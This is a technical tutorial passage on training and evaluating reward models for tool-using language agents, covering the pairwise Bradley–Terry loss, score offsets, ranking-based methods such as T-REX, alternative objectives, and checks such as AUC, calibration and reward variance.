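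A high result proves only that a shortcut exists, and the reward model may still have learned to judge quality. To find out, a developer can collect pairs in which the shortcut favors the worse trajectory, such as a short, careless trajectory against a longer, correct one, or a flawed trajectory by the larger model against a sound one by AutoTIR. A model that has learned to judge quality should still rank most of these pairs correctly, while one that relies on the shortcut should do worse than chance.

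If the reward model fails, the pairs need to change. For AutoTraj, the simplest change would be to add pairs in which AutoTIR generated both trajectories. Another would be to have the larger model reword the bad trajectories while preserving their mistakes, so that both trajectories in a pair are in its wording. The reworded trajectories would need checking, since a capable model may correct an error while rewording it. Small edits like those in Plan-RewardBench avoid this risk for faults in the agent's prose. Natural pairs can supply the bad searches and unnecessary tool calls that small edits leave out.

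## Training the reward model with a pairwise ranking loss

A trajectory reward model is usually an ordinary language model with a different last layer. At each token, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which its last layer converts into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built a reward model from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with a linear last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Gong and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model they trained as the policy.

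The input is the query followed by the complete trajectory. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the score comes from the last token, whose hidden state reflects the whole input. The new layer also produces a number at every earlier token, but the standard method discards these, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out.

The reward model processes tool results like any other text. It isn't trained to generate text, so it doesn't need the mask used in the policy's training. Without the search result, it couldn't detect that an agent reported 1887 when the page gave 1889.

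### From comparisons to a loss

The training data contain no target scores, only the information that one trajectory is better than another. To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

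$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers, so the next step is to write the strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the network's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. For a query $q$ with better trajectory $\tau^+$ and worse trajectory $\tau^-$, the loss is

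$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,\tau^+) - r(q,\tau^-)\big)$$

AutoTraj averages this loss over its 7,178 pairs. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives the same loss for pairs of reasoning traces written for the same prompt.

Suppose the better trajectory scores 1.2 and the worse one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the model's probability for the correct order is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

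Writing $\Delta$ for the gap and $\phi$ for the network's weights, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\phi L = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla_\phi r(q,\tau^+) - \nabla_\phi r(q,\tau^-)\big)$$

A step against this gradient raises the better trajectory's score and lowers the worse one's. The factor $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ scales the pair's contribution to the step.

| Gap $\Delta$ | Probability of the correct order | Loss | Weight $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$ |
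|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The gradient weight on a pair is one half when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 when the model scores the worse trajectory far above the better one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining, but is slightly inaccurate in describing the gradient as largest when the scores are similar. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), on rewards for robots, says more accurately that the loss concentrates on pairs that are ambiguous or in the wrong order.

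The gradient shrinks as the score gap grows, which should help AutoTraj with its imbalanced data, where 79% of the pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer. Suppose the model already separates all of those pairs by a gap of 4 but gives equal scores to both answers in the pairs where both are correct. The equally scored pairs would then carry about 88% of the total gradient weight, even though they are only 21% of the data.

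Wrong labels cause trouble for the same reason. If a label is wrong and the model scores the trajectory labeled worse much higher, the pair keeps a weight near 1 and training keeps moving the scores in the wrong direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$. This lowers the weight at a gap of −4 from 0.98 to 0.24, and the weight approaches zero as the gap becomes more negative. AutoTraj uses the loss without this change, although its rule about words like "recheck" probably mislabels some careful trajectories.

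### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Take any reward model $r$ and add to each score a constant $C(q)$ that depends on the query but not on the trajectory:

$$r'(q,\tau) = r(q,\tau) + C(q)$$

For any pair of trajectories that answer the same query,

$$r'(q,\tau^+) - r'(q,\tau^-) = r(q,\tau^+) + C(q) - r(q,\tau^-) - C(q) = r(q,\tau^+) - r(q,\tau^-)$$

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss on every pair, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. This holds even if the constant is different for every query.

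Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 for two attempts at the Eiffel Tower question therefore fit the data as well as scores of −0.8 and −1.6. Scores are also comparable only within a query, so a trajectory that scores 1.2 on one question may be worse than a trajectory that scores 0.4 on another. In practice, the network shares its weights across all queries, so it will settle on some offset for each query's scores, but the training pairs don't make that offset meaningful.

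GRPO is largely unaffected by this, because subtracting the group's average removes any constant shared by all rollouts for a query. The constant does matter when a reward rule treats zero as special. For example, Gong and colleagues replace negative trajectory scores with 0 before adding them to the reward. If two trajectories score 1.2 and 0.4, both get a bonus and the better one gets more. If they score −0.8 and −1.6, which is equally valid because the difference is the same, neither gets a bonus and the reward model's ranking is lost.

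Changing the scale of the scores does change the loss. Doubling scores of 1.2 and 0.4 widens the gap between them from 0.8 to 1.6 and lowers the loss from 0.37 to 0.18. If the model can order every training pair correctly, it can always lower the loss further by widening all the gaps, so the scale depends partly on when training stops.

To fix the zero point, developers can add a centring term to the loss. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) penalises the squared sum of the two scores in a pair:

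$$L_{\text{centred}} = L + \eta\,\big(r(q,\tau^+) + r(q,\tau^-)\big)^2$$

$\eta$ is a small positive number. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the sum is 1.6 and the penalty is $2.56\,\eta$. Subtracting 0.8 from both scores, giving 0.4 and −0.4, removes the penalty and leaves the ranking loss unchanged.

*Helping or Herding?* needed the centring term because it combined several reward models, and taking the median or minimum of their scores makes no sense if each model has its own offset for a query. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses a centring term, because it treats disagreement between several scoring layers as a sign of uncertainty. Without centring, some of that disagreement would come from arbitrary offsets.

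Centring places zero halfway between the scores of the better and the worse trajectory in a training pair. In AutoTraj, this would be halfway between a poor attempt and its repair, which is different from the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable work. Gong and colleagues' loss has no centring term, so the point at which their rule cuts off scores is an arbitrary result of training.

Normalising the scores afterwards is a weaker remedy. Christiano and colleagues shifted and scaled their predicted rewards to have zero mean and constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine the rewards' absolute level. This is enough for a single game, but with thousands of queries, applying the same shift to all of them doesn't remove the differences in score level between queries.

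### From video clips to ranked trajectories

Christiano and colleagues brought this loss into deep reinforcement learning. People watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. A network predicted a reward for each moment of a clip, and the sum of these rewards replaced $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. With 700 comparisons, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

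People kept labelling clips while the agent learned. When the team instead used only comparisons from the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. AutoTraj trains its reward model once, before reinforcement learning begins, so it runs the same risk when the policy writes trajectories unlike those in its training pairs.

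Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, replaced continuous labelling with a fixed set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. For most Atari games, their method, T-REX, used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked by true score, and trained the reward on 6,000 pairs of excerpts. An agent trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout it scored 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. Imitation could hardly have done this, but a ranking shows which behaviour is better, and a reward model can sometimes extend that pattern beyond its examples.

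The ranking need not be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, their labels matched the true order in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. The agent still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the need for human ranking as well. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then makes it take random actions at increasing rates. It ranks the resulting trajectories by these rates, since more random actions should lead to worse performance. The final agents beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks.

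The paper also explains why rankings are so informative. A constant reward makes any demonstration optimal, but it is inconsistent with every strict ranking. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out some of the possible weights. If the comparisons cut the space of weights at random, about seven of them would remove 99% of it. Real comparisons are far from random, but this ideal case makes it less surprising that a few thousand pairs can train a usable reward model.

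D-REX makes decent behaviour worse, whereas AutoTraj repairs failures. D-REX's pairs still allow a similar shortcut, because a reward model may learn to recognise random movements instead of poor play.

### A sum over states or a single number

T-REX and a trajectory reward model are trained with the same loss, but T-REX computes a reward for each state of the game and adds these up, while the trajectory reward model returns one number for the whole trajectory.

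Summing per-step rewards makes better use of scarce data. Twelve full demonstrations form only 66 pairs, but T-REX can cut thousands of excerpts from them because a sum can also be computed for part of a trajectory. The labels on these excerpts are noisy, since a good game can contain a bad stretch. Summing also provides a reward at every step of reinforcement learning, but these rewards are less informative than they look because the comparisons constrain only their total. A reward of 0.4 at each of three steps fits a comparison as well as 1.2 at the last step and nothing before it.

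However, a sum of separate scores cannot capture a quality that depends on how steps relate to each other, and T-REX's Atari network scores only four frames at a time. For example, a second search for the opening year of the Eiffel Tower is wasteful if the first search returned the right year but sensible if it returned the wrong one. A model that reads the whole trajectory can distinguish these cases and can check the final answer against a tool result from much earlier.

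Summing rewards also creates a problem with episode length. T-REX mostly compares excerpts of equal length, and for those comparisons, adding a constant to every state's reward leaves the loss unchanged. But in a game that can end early, a positive constant rewards the agent for staying alive. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues passed each reward through a sigmoid, which makes every reward positive. In Pong, the learned reward favoured longer games with no clear win or loss, which they attribute to overfitting. D-REX outperformed a bonus of 1 per time step in every game but Pong, so survival alone does not explain most of its results.

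Scoring the whole trajectory with a single number avoids this problem, though the reward model can still learn from the pairs to prefer short or long trajectories. The main drawbacks are that training requires complete trajectories and the score does not show which step was at fault.

### Other training objectives

Instead of ranking pairs, a developer can ask a language model whether a trajectory is good and read off the probability that the next token is "yes". If the model's raw outputs for the two tokens are $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, and only these two count, then

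$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})$$

The same sigmoid now applies to one trajectory at a time, so a difference of zero between the two outputs means even odds that the trajectory is good. Suppose the difference is 1.2 for the good trajectory and 0.4 for the bad one. The order is right, and the good trajectory's loss is a low 0.26. But the bad trajectory's loss is 0.91, because the model still gives it a 60% chance of being good. Training will push the bad trajectory's difference below zero, which a ranking loss would never require.

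Training on single trajectories requires labels that mean the same thing for every query. It also lets the model lower its loss just by recognising easy queries, unless each query has as many good examples as bad ones. Chen and colleagues got better results with pairs than with single trajectories, which also supports ranking.

A model can also read two trajectories together and express its choice between them through a special token. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for videos of robots, compared this method with the Bradley–Terry loss. On unfamiliar data, the rank correlation between its scores and the true order (1 for a perfect match, 0 for none) was 0.655 with the joint reading and 0.325 with Bradley–Terry, probably because joint reading lets the model compare details of the two videos directly. Robot videos differ greatly from tool-use text, so the size of the gain may be different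 there. Choosing between two trajectories also doesn't give either one a score, and Robometer has separate outputs for progress and success.

Regression trains the reward model to predict a number, such as the chance of success. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgentRM*, using a simulated online shop, a simulated household and ScienceWorld. An agent explored each task as a tree. At a given state, it tried several actions, continued from each one to the end of the task, and the average of the final rewards became the state's value. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict these values by minimising the squared error.

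The reward model was tested on nine kinds of task, six of them new to it. An agent made five attempts at each task, and the attempt that the reward model scored highest was kept.

| How the agent's attempt was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 52.7 |
| Best of five, untrained language model as judge | 52.1 |
| Best of five, reward derived from a model trained on final rewards only | 54.7 |
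| Best of five, regression on tree-search values | 61.5 |

Regression clearly performed better, but the two trained models also learned from different data, so the objective may not explain the whole difference. Xia and colleagues did not test a pairwise loss, so their results don't show whether regression works better than ranking.

A value depends on the agent that finishes the attempt, since a position that is hopeless for a weak agent may be easy for a strong one. AgentRM was trained on an 8-billion-parameter agent's attempts but still transferred fairly well, raising a 70-billion-parameter agent's average score from 62.4 to 74.9. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's average also rose, but its score fell from 80.0 to 48.3 on tasks that query tools for information, which are the kind that matter for a tool-using agent.

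AutoTraj's answer reward already measures whether a complete trajectory succeeded. A reward model trained by regression on final success would predict the same thing, so it would add little when several rollouts are all correct.

A reward model can also write out its reasoning. Li and colleagues trained ToolRM to evaluate two replies in words and then name the better one. They used GRPO, in which the model writes several critiques of the same pair, and each critique earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the right choice and 0 if it doesn't. They swapped the order of the two replies in half of the examples to keep the model from favouring a position. The training raised accuracy by up to 14.28%, and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters chose the better reply more accurately than Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, much larger models from 2025. A person can read a critique to see why a reply lost, but the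 explanation may be unsound because the training rewards only the final choice.

Writing critiques is slow, and the number of possible comparisons grows quickly with group size, reaching 28 pairs for eight rollouts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on software-engineering agents, reduces this to 20 with a schedule like a chess tournament's, then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. A model with a scalar output reads each of the eight rollouts once and writes no critique.

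| Objective | Label needed | Output | Is zero fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking | Which of two is better | One score per trajectory | No |
| Yes or no token | Good or bad | Probability | Yes, even odds |
| Regression | A number, such as success rate | Predicted number | Yes, by the labels |
| Critique, then choice | Which of two is better | Text and a choice | There is no score |

### What a comparison leaves out

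A pairwise label records which of two trajectories is better, but not by how much. One AutoTraj pair may contain a correct answer and a complete failure, while another may contain two correct answers, one ranked lower only because it included the word "recheck". Both pairs have the same label, so a wide gap between the two trajectories' scores lowers the loss equally in both.

The usual argument for training on comparisons is that they are easier to get right than absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested labels from a program that knew the true reward. With these labels, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting the rewards themselves in the robotics tasks, where the size of rewards varied greatly. Neither method was consistently better in the Atari games, where the team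 had reduced rewards to little more than their sign.

Collecting several judgments of the same pair can also recover some of the lost information. If judges prefer one trajectory to the other 90% of the time, the best-fitting score gap is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the gap is about 0.4. Allowing judges to declare a tie adds more information, because a tie pulls the two scores together.

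Neither defence is strong in AutoTraj's case. Its labels come from a perfectly consistent formula, which produces a number that the procedure then reduces to a label. Each trajectory appears in only one pair, with one verdict and no ties, so repeated judgments can't reveal how close a pair was. The network can learn the size of a gap only by generalising across similar pairs. However, keeping the formula's numbers would not obviously be better, because they depend heavily on a few listed words.

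Bradley–Terry also assumes that a single scale explains all the preferences. Suppose judges prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity, and C to A for clarity. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever the true preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the developer sampled. Two reward models trained on different mixtures of the same kinds of pair could then rank the same rollouts differently, even if every label is correct. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

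### Context length, pairs per query and overfitting

AutoTraj's trajectories are short, with the finished agent averaging 251 tokens per attempt. A research agent that reads dozens of web pages can produce a trajectory that exceeds the reward model's maximum input and has to be shortened. Cutting off the end is the worst choice because it removes the final answer. Shortening each long tool result is safer, as long as the query, the agent's own text and the answer are kept. Trajectories should be shortened the same way in reward model training and in reinforcement learning, or the reward model will score a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

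*AgentRM* offers some evidence on how much the tool results matter. When Xia and colleagues removed the environment's responses from the reward model's input, the average score fell only from 61.5 to 61.2. Removing the agent's reasoning instead lowered it to 61.1, and removing both lowered it to 58.3. The actions alone evidently contain much of the information. But the effect varied widely between tasks, and in ScienceWorld, removing the responses lowered the score from 50.1 to 43.4. A list of actions also can't show that an agent misquoted its source, so it would be unwise to drop the tool results altogether for question answering.

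A developer can form up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs from $n$ trajectories for the same query. AutoTraj has at most two pairs per question, but eight ranked trajectories would give 28. Each trajectory would then appear in seven pairs, so the model trains on it seven times in a single pass through the data and can begin to memorise it. The query also counts 28 times as much as a query with one pair, unless the developer divides its loss by the number of pairs.

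Adding more varied queries probably helps more than adding pairs for the same queries. For games and robots, at least, ranking a small sample can be enough. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) used T-REX's loss to add rewards to recorded behaviour, and its results barely changed when only 5% of the trajectories were ranked instead of all of them. Language agents seem to need more data. AgentRM scored 57.6 with about 4,000 training states, and its score was still rising steadily at 353,000.

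A network with billions of parameters can easily memorise a few thousand pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* got its best reward model from a single pass through the data, with 256 pairs per update. At that batch size, one pass through AutoTraj's pairs would give only 28 updates, so the right number of passes could well be different. Gong and colleagues give such settings only in their released code.

To choose when to stop training, one holds out some questions, with all of their pairs, and stops when the loss on them begins to rise. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of their data for each network and adjusted the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The held-out loss can rise while the share of correctly ordered pairs stays the same, because the model keeps widening the gaps between its scores, which greatly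 increases the loss on the few pairs it misorders.

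## Checking the reward model before it is used for training

The held-out loss helps a developer decide when to stop training the reward model, but it gives little idea of how well the scores will work as rewards. Scoring saved trajectories takes far less compute than a failed reinforcement learning run, so it makes sense to test the scores first. The usual checks are accuracy on held-out pairs, best-of-n selection, AUC and calibration, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

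In this invented example, two reward models, X and Y, score four attempts at each of two queries on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Query | Attempt | Answer | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | b | Right | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | c | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | d | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | e | Right | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | f | Wrong | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | g | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.7 |
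| 2 | h | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Held-out pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better trajectory higher, measured on queries it did not see in training. The first query gives four pairs of one right and one wrong attempt, and the second gives three. X orders all seven correctly. Y orders five correctly (71%) because it scores attempt b below both wrong attempts.

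Tests of this kind dominate public benchmarks for reward models, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). The result depends heavily on which pairs are tested. Most of AutoTraj's pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so its accuracy on pairs of two correct trajectories should be reported separately. Holding out a tenth of the data would provide only about 149 such pairs for testing. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

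A reward model's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the trajectories it is tested on. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models for ordinary chat replies, treating a strong existing reward model's preferences as the true ones. One model, trained only on replies from a public dataset, correctly ordered 76.2% of pairs from that dataset but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's replies, scored 63.0% on the dataset pairs and 66.0% on the policy's pairs. The first model would have done better on a public benchmark, although the second was better at judging the text it would score during the policy's training.

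The equivalent test for AutoTraj would use the fine-tuned policy's attempts at held-out questions, several per question, because these attempts resemble the first rollouts of reinforcement learning.

### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the agent makes $n$ attempts at each query, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. X and Y both choose attempts a and e, so both get 100%. Choosing at random would succeed half the time on the first query and a quarter of the time on the second, an average of 37.5%.

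A reward model's score at choosing among attempts needs to be compared with the scores of random choice and a perfect selector. Wang and colleagues had several evaluators choose among four attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent on BFCL, a public test of tool calling. Random choice scored 49.3, and a perfect selector would have scored 61.5. The language model Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, about 48% of the possible gain over random choice, and Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 52.1, about 23% of the possible gain.

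Best-of-4 selection uses only the top score, so it cannot reveal errors in the other scores, which reinforcement learning also uses. If Y's score were the whole reward for the first query, GRPO would give the four attempts advantages of +1.09, −1.53, +0.65 and −0.22. Training would then discourage attempt b the most, although it is right, and encourage attempt c, although it is wrong.

### AUC and calibration

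AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good trajectory scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across both queries, the example has three right attempts and five wrong ones, which makes 15 pairs. X orders 14 correctly, for an AUC of 0.93. Its one mistake is scoring attempt e below attempt c, which answers a different query. Y orders 11 correctly, for an AUC of 0.73.

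Calibration measures whether scores work as probabilities. Of all the trajectories that score about 0.7, about 70% should succeed. To compute the expected calibration error, or ECE, a developer sorts $n$ trajectories into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by score and compares each bin's average score with its success rate:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate in } B_m - \text{average score in } B_m\big|$$

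With two bins, divided at 0.5, the example gives:

| Model | Bin | Attempts | Average score | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Below 0.5 | 4 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 |
| X | 0.5 and above | 4 | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Y | Below 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.5 and above | 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The calibration error is 0.125 for X and 0.41 for Y.

When a reward model is trained with a pairwise ranking loss, like AutoTraj's, the gap between two trajectories' scores implies a probability that the higher-scored one is better. A developer can check these probabilities on held-out pairs. Among pairs with a gap of about 2, for example, the higher-scored trajectory should be the better one about 88% of the time. A single score is not a probability of success, and its zero point is arbitrary. A developer can convert single scores to probabilities by fitting a logistic curve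 to held-out successes and failures, but one curve cannot correct an offset that differs from query to query.

Both AUC and ECE can make a model look better than it is when they pool attempts from many queries. Suppose a model Z ignores the attempt and outputs the query's success rate, 0.5 for every attempt at the first query and 0.25 for every attempt at the second. Its ECE is 0 and its AUC is 0.63, but it can't distinguish between attempts at the same query, so its scores would have no effect under GRPO. Computing AUC separately for each query and averaging the results avoids this problem. Z then gets 0.5, Y gets 0.75 and X gets 1.

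### Two models that selected equally well

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found a real case much like that of X and Y. They built reward models for agents that fix problems in software projects. A trajectory's score is the reward model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the agent solved the problem. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, with 32 attempts at each.

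The team compared two early reward models, A and B. Best-of-n selection raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 points with A and 4.5 points with B. When the team used the scores as rewards, training with A improved the agent smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. B's AUC was 0.095 lower than A's, and its calibration error was about three times as high. On eight randomly chosen tasks, A's scores separated successes from failures well enough to set a reliable threshold, but B's scores for the two groups overlapped.

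It is hard to tell from this comparison which weakness caused the collapse. A and B each learned from 20,000 trajectories, but A's data came from several agents and sources and had two good trajectories for every bad one. B's data came from a single source, did not include the policy's own attempts, and had four bad trajectories for every good one. In later experiments that changed one of these factors at a time, AUC moved by less than 0.04, so no single factor seems to explain the gap of 0.095. The team also pooled all tasks when computing AUC, so some of the gap could reflect how well each model recognises easy tasks. The comparison does show that two models with similar selection results can differ greatly in how well they work as rewards.

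A reward model with a good AUC can still be poor at picking a successful attempt from several. On attempts by one agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an earlier reward model from the SWE-Gym project had an AUC of 0.776, close to the finished SWE-RM's 0.783. But when each model picked the best of 32 attempts, the success rate was 62.0% with SWE-RM and only 51.2% with the SWE-Gym model, slightly below the agent's 51.6% with a single attempt. One likely reason is that the SWE-Gym model could read only 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues set the same limit for their own model, it could score just 12.5% of trajectories. Raising the limit to 256,000 let it score all of them and raised best-of-32 success with a stronger agent from 67.4% to 74.4%.

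### What the theory explains

An appendix to *SWE-RM* connects each measure to the policy's update. It treats the score $r(\tau)$ as the whole reward and compares the resulting update with the ideal one, which would use $c(\tau)$, equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

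Here $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy produces trajectory $\tau$. The failure rate of best-of-n selection is the probability that a failed attempt has the largest reward among $n$ attempts. The quantity $1 - \text{AUC}$ is the share of success–failure pairs in which the failure gets the larger reward. AUC therefore depends on how the reward model ranks the whole group, while best-of-n selection depends only on which attempt ranks first.

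The argument about calibration is weaker. Model Z is a counterexample to the appendix's claim that perfect calibration makes the two updates equal on average. Z is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every attempt at a query the same score, so its average update is zero. The ideal update is not zero, because it favors the successful attempts. A calibrated score gives the success rate among trajectories with that score, but it doesn't identify which of them succeeded.

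Halving every score of a well-calibrated model ruins its calibration but makes the updates less variable. This contradicts the appendix's additional claim that poor calibration always makes the updates more variable.

GRPO weakens the link further because it cancels any error that a whole group shares. Calibration should matter most when a rule compares the score with a fixed threshold or adds it to other rewards, because the score's absolute size or scale then affects the result.

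### How much data, and in what mixture

Shum and colleagues also varied how much data the reward model was trained on. With more than about 20,000 trajectories, selection generally improved as the number of attempts grew, but with fewer than 5,000 it could get worse. More attempts make it more likely that the model will score an unfamiliar failure far too high, and one such error is enough for it to select a failed attempt.

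Best-of-n selection improved little when the reward model was trained on more than 25,000 trajectories, but the model's scores continued to separate successes from failures more clearly up to 100,000. The calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000. A developer who looked only at best-of-n results would have stopped collecting data too early.

These numbers come from long programming trajectories and may not apply to AutoTraj's short ones. For instance, Chen and colleagues improved selection in ScienceWorld with about 4,000 pairs.

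The ratio of good to bad examples had its largest effect on calibration:

| Good to bad | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
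| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The reward models scored attempts by two Qwen3-Coder agents, Flash and Max. A 2:1 ratio of good to bad training examples was best overall, though 1:4 gave slightly better selection for Max. Part of the reason is probably that a yes-or-no model's scores reflect how common success is in its training data. At 1:8, only 11% of the examples are good, while Flash succeeds on 51.6% of single attempts and Max on 67.0%, so the scores would tend to be too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because 1:1 would then suit Flash best.

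This result has little direct relevance to AutoTraj, because its pairs fix the ratio of good to bad trajectories at 1:1 and a ranking loss does not teach the reward model how common success is. The source of the trajectories is more relevant. Mixing attempts by the agent under test with those of another model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a higher AUC than using either alone (for Flash, 0.804 compared with 0.785 and 0.778).

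### Scores that barely vary

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin and colleagues explain this through reward variance, the variance of the scores among outputs that the policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(\tau) - r(\tau'))^2\big]$$

where $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are independent rollouts for the same query. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and variance on the distances between them. A model could put large gaps between outputs that the policy never writes and tiny gaps between those it does. Its accuracy would be perfect, but the policy would get almost no push in any direction.

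Their first theorem gives a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The limit grows as $\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$, so making the reward variance 1,000 times smaller makes the limit ten times larger. A second theorem, for a simplified policy, shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to one good output and badly misorders the rest. For best-of-n selection, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal, which helps explain why reward models can rank differently for selection than for training.

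To test this, the team took the true reward in their chat experiment and shrank the gaps between its scores without changing their order. After all the rewards were scaled to a common range, this version had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the learned models. It improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first two passes through the data, one learned model worked better than the original true reward, which had a variance of 0.256.

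Across the models, the increase in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative sign means little, because these correlations come from only a few models, one of which the team built to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because with a learned reward the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall.

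The main experiments used an algorithm that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, but GRPO does. When only the trajectory scores differ within a group, GRPO enlarges small gaps between them, so these gaps don't slow learning, but they may be noise. When the answer rewards also differ, their differences dominate, and small gaps in trajectory score have little effect.

It is therefore useful to compare the spread of scores within a group with how much a score changes when someone rewords a trajectory without changing its substance. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) provides some support from robotics, where reward models that were more stable under paraphrase also ordered pairs of trajectories more accurately.

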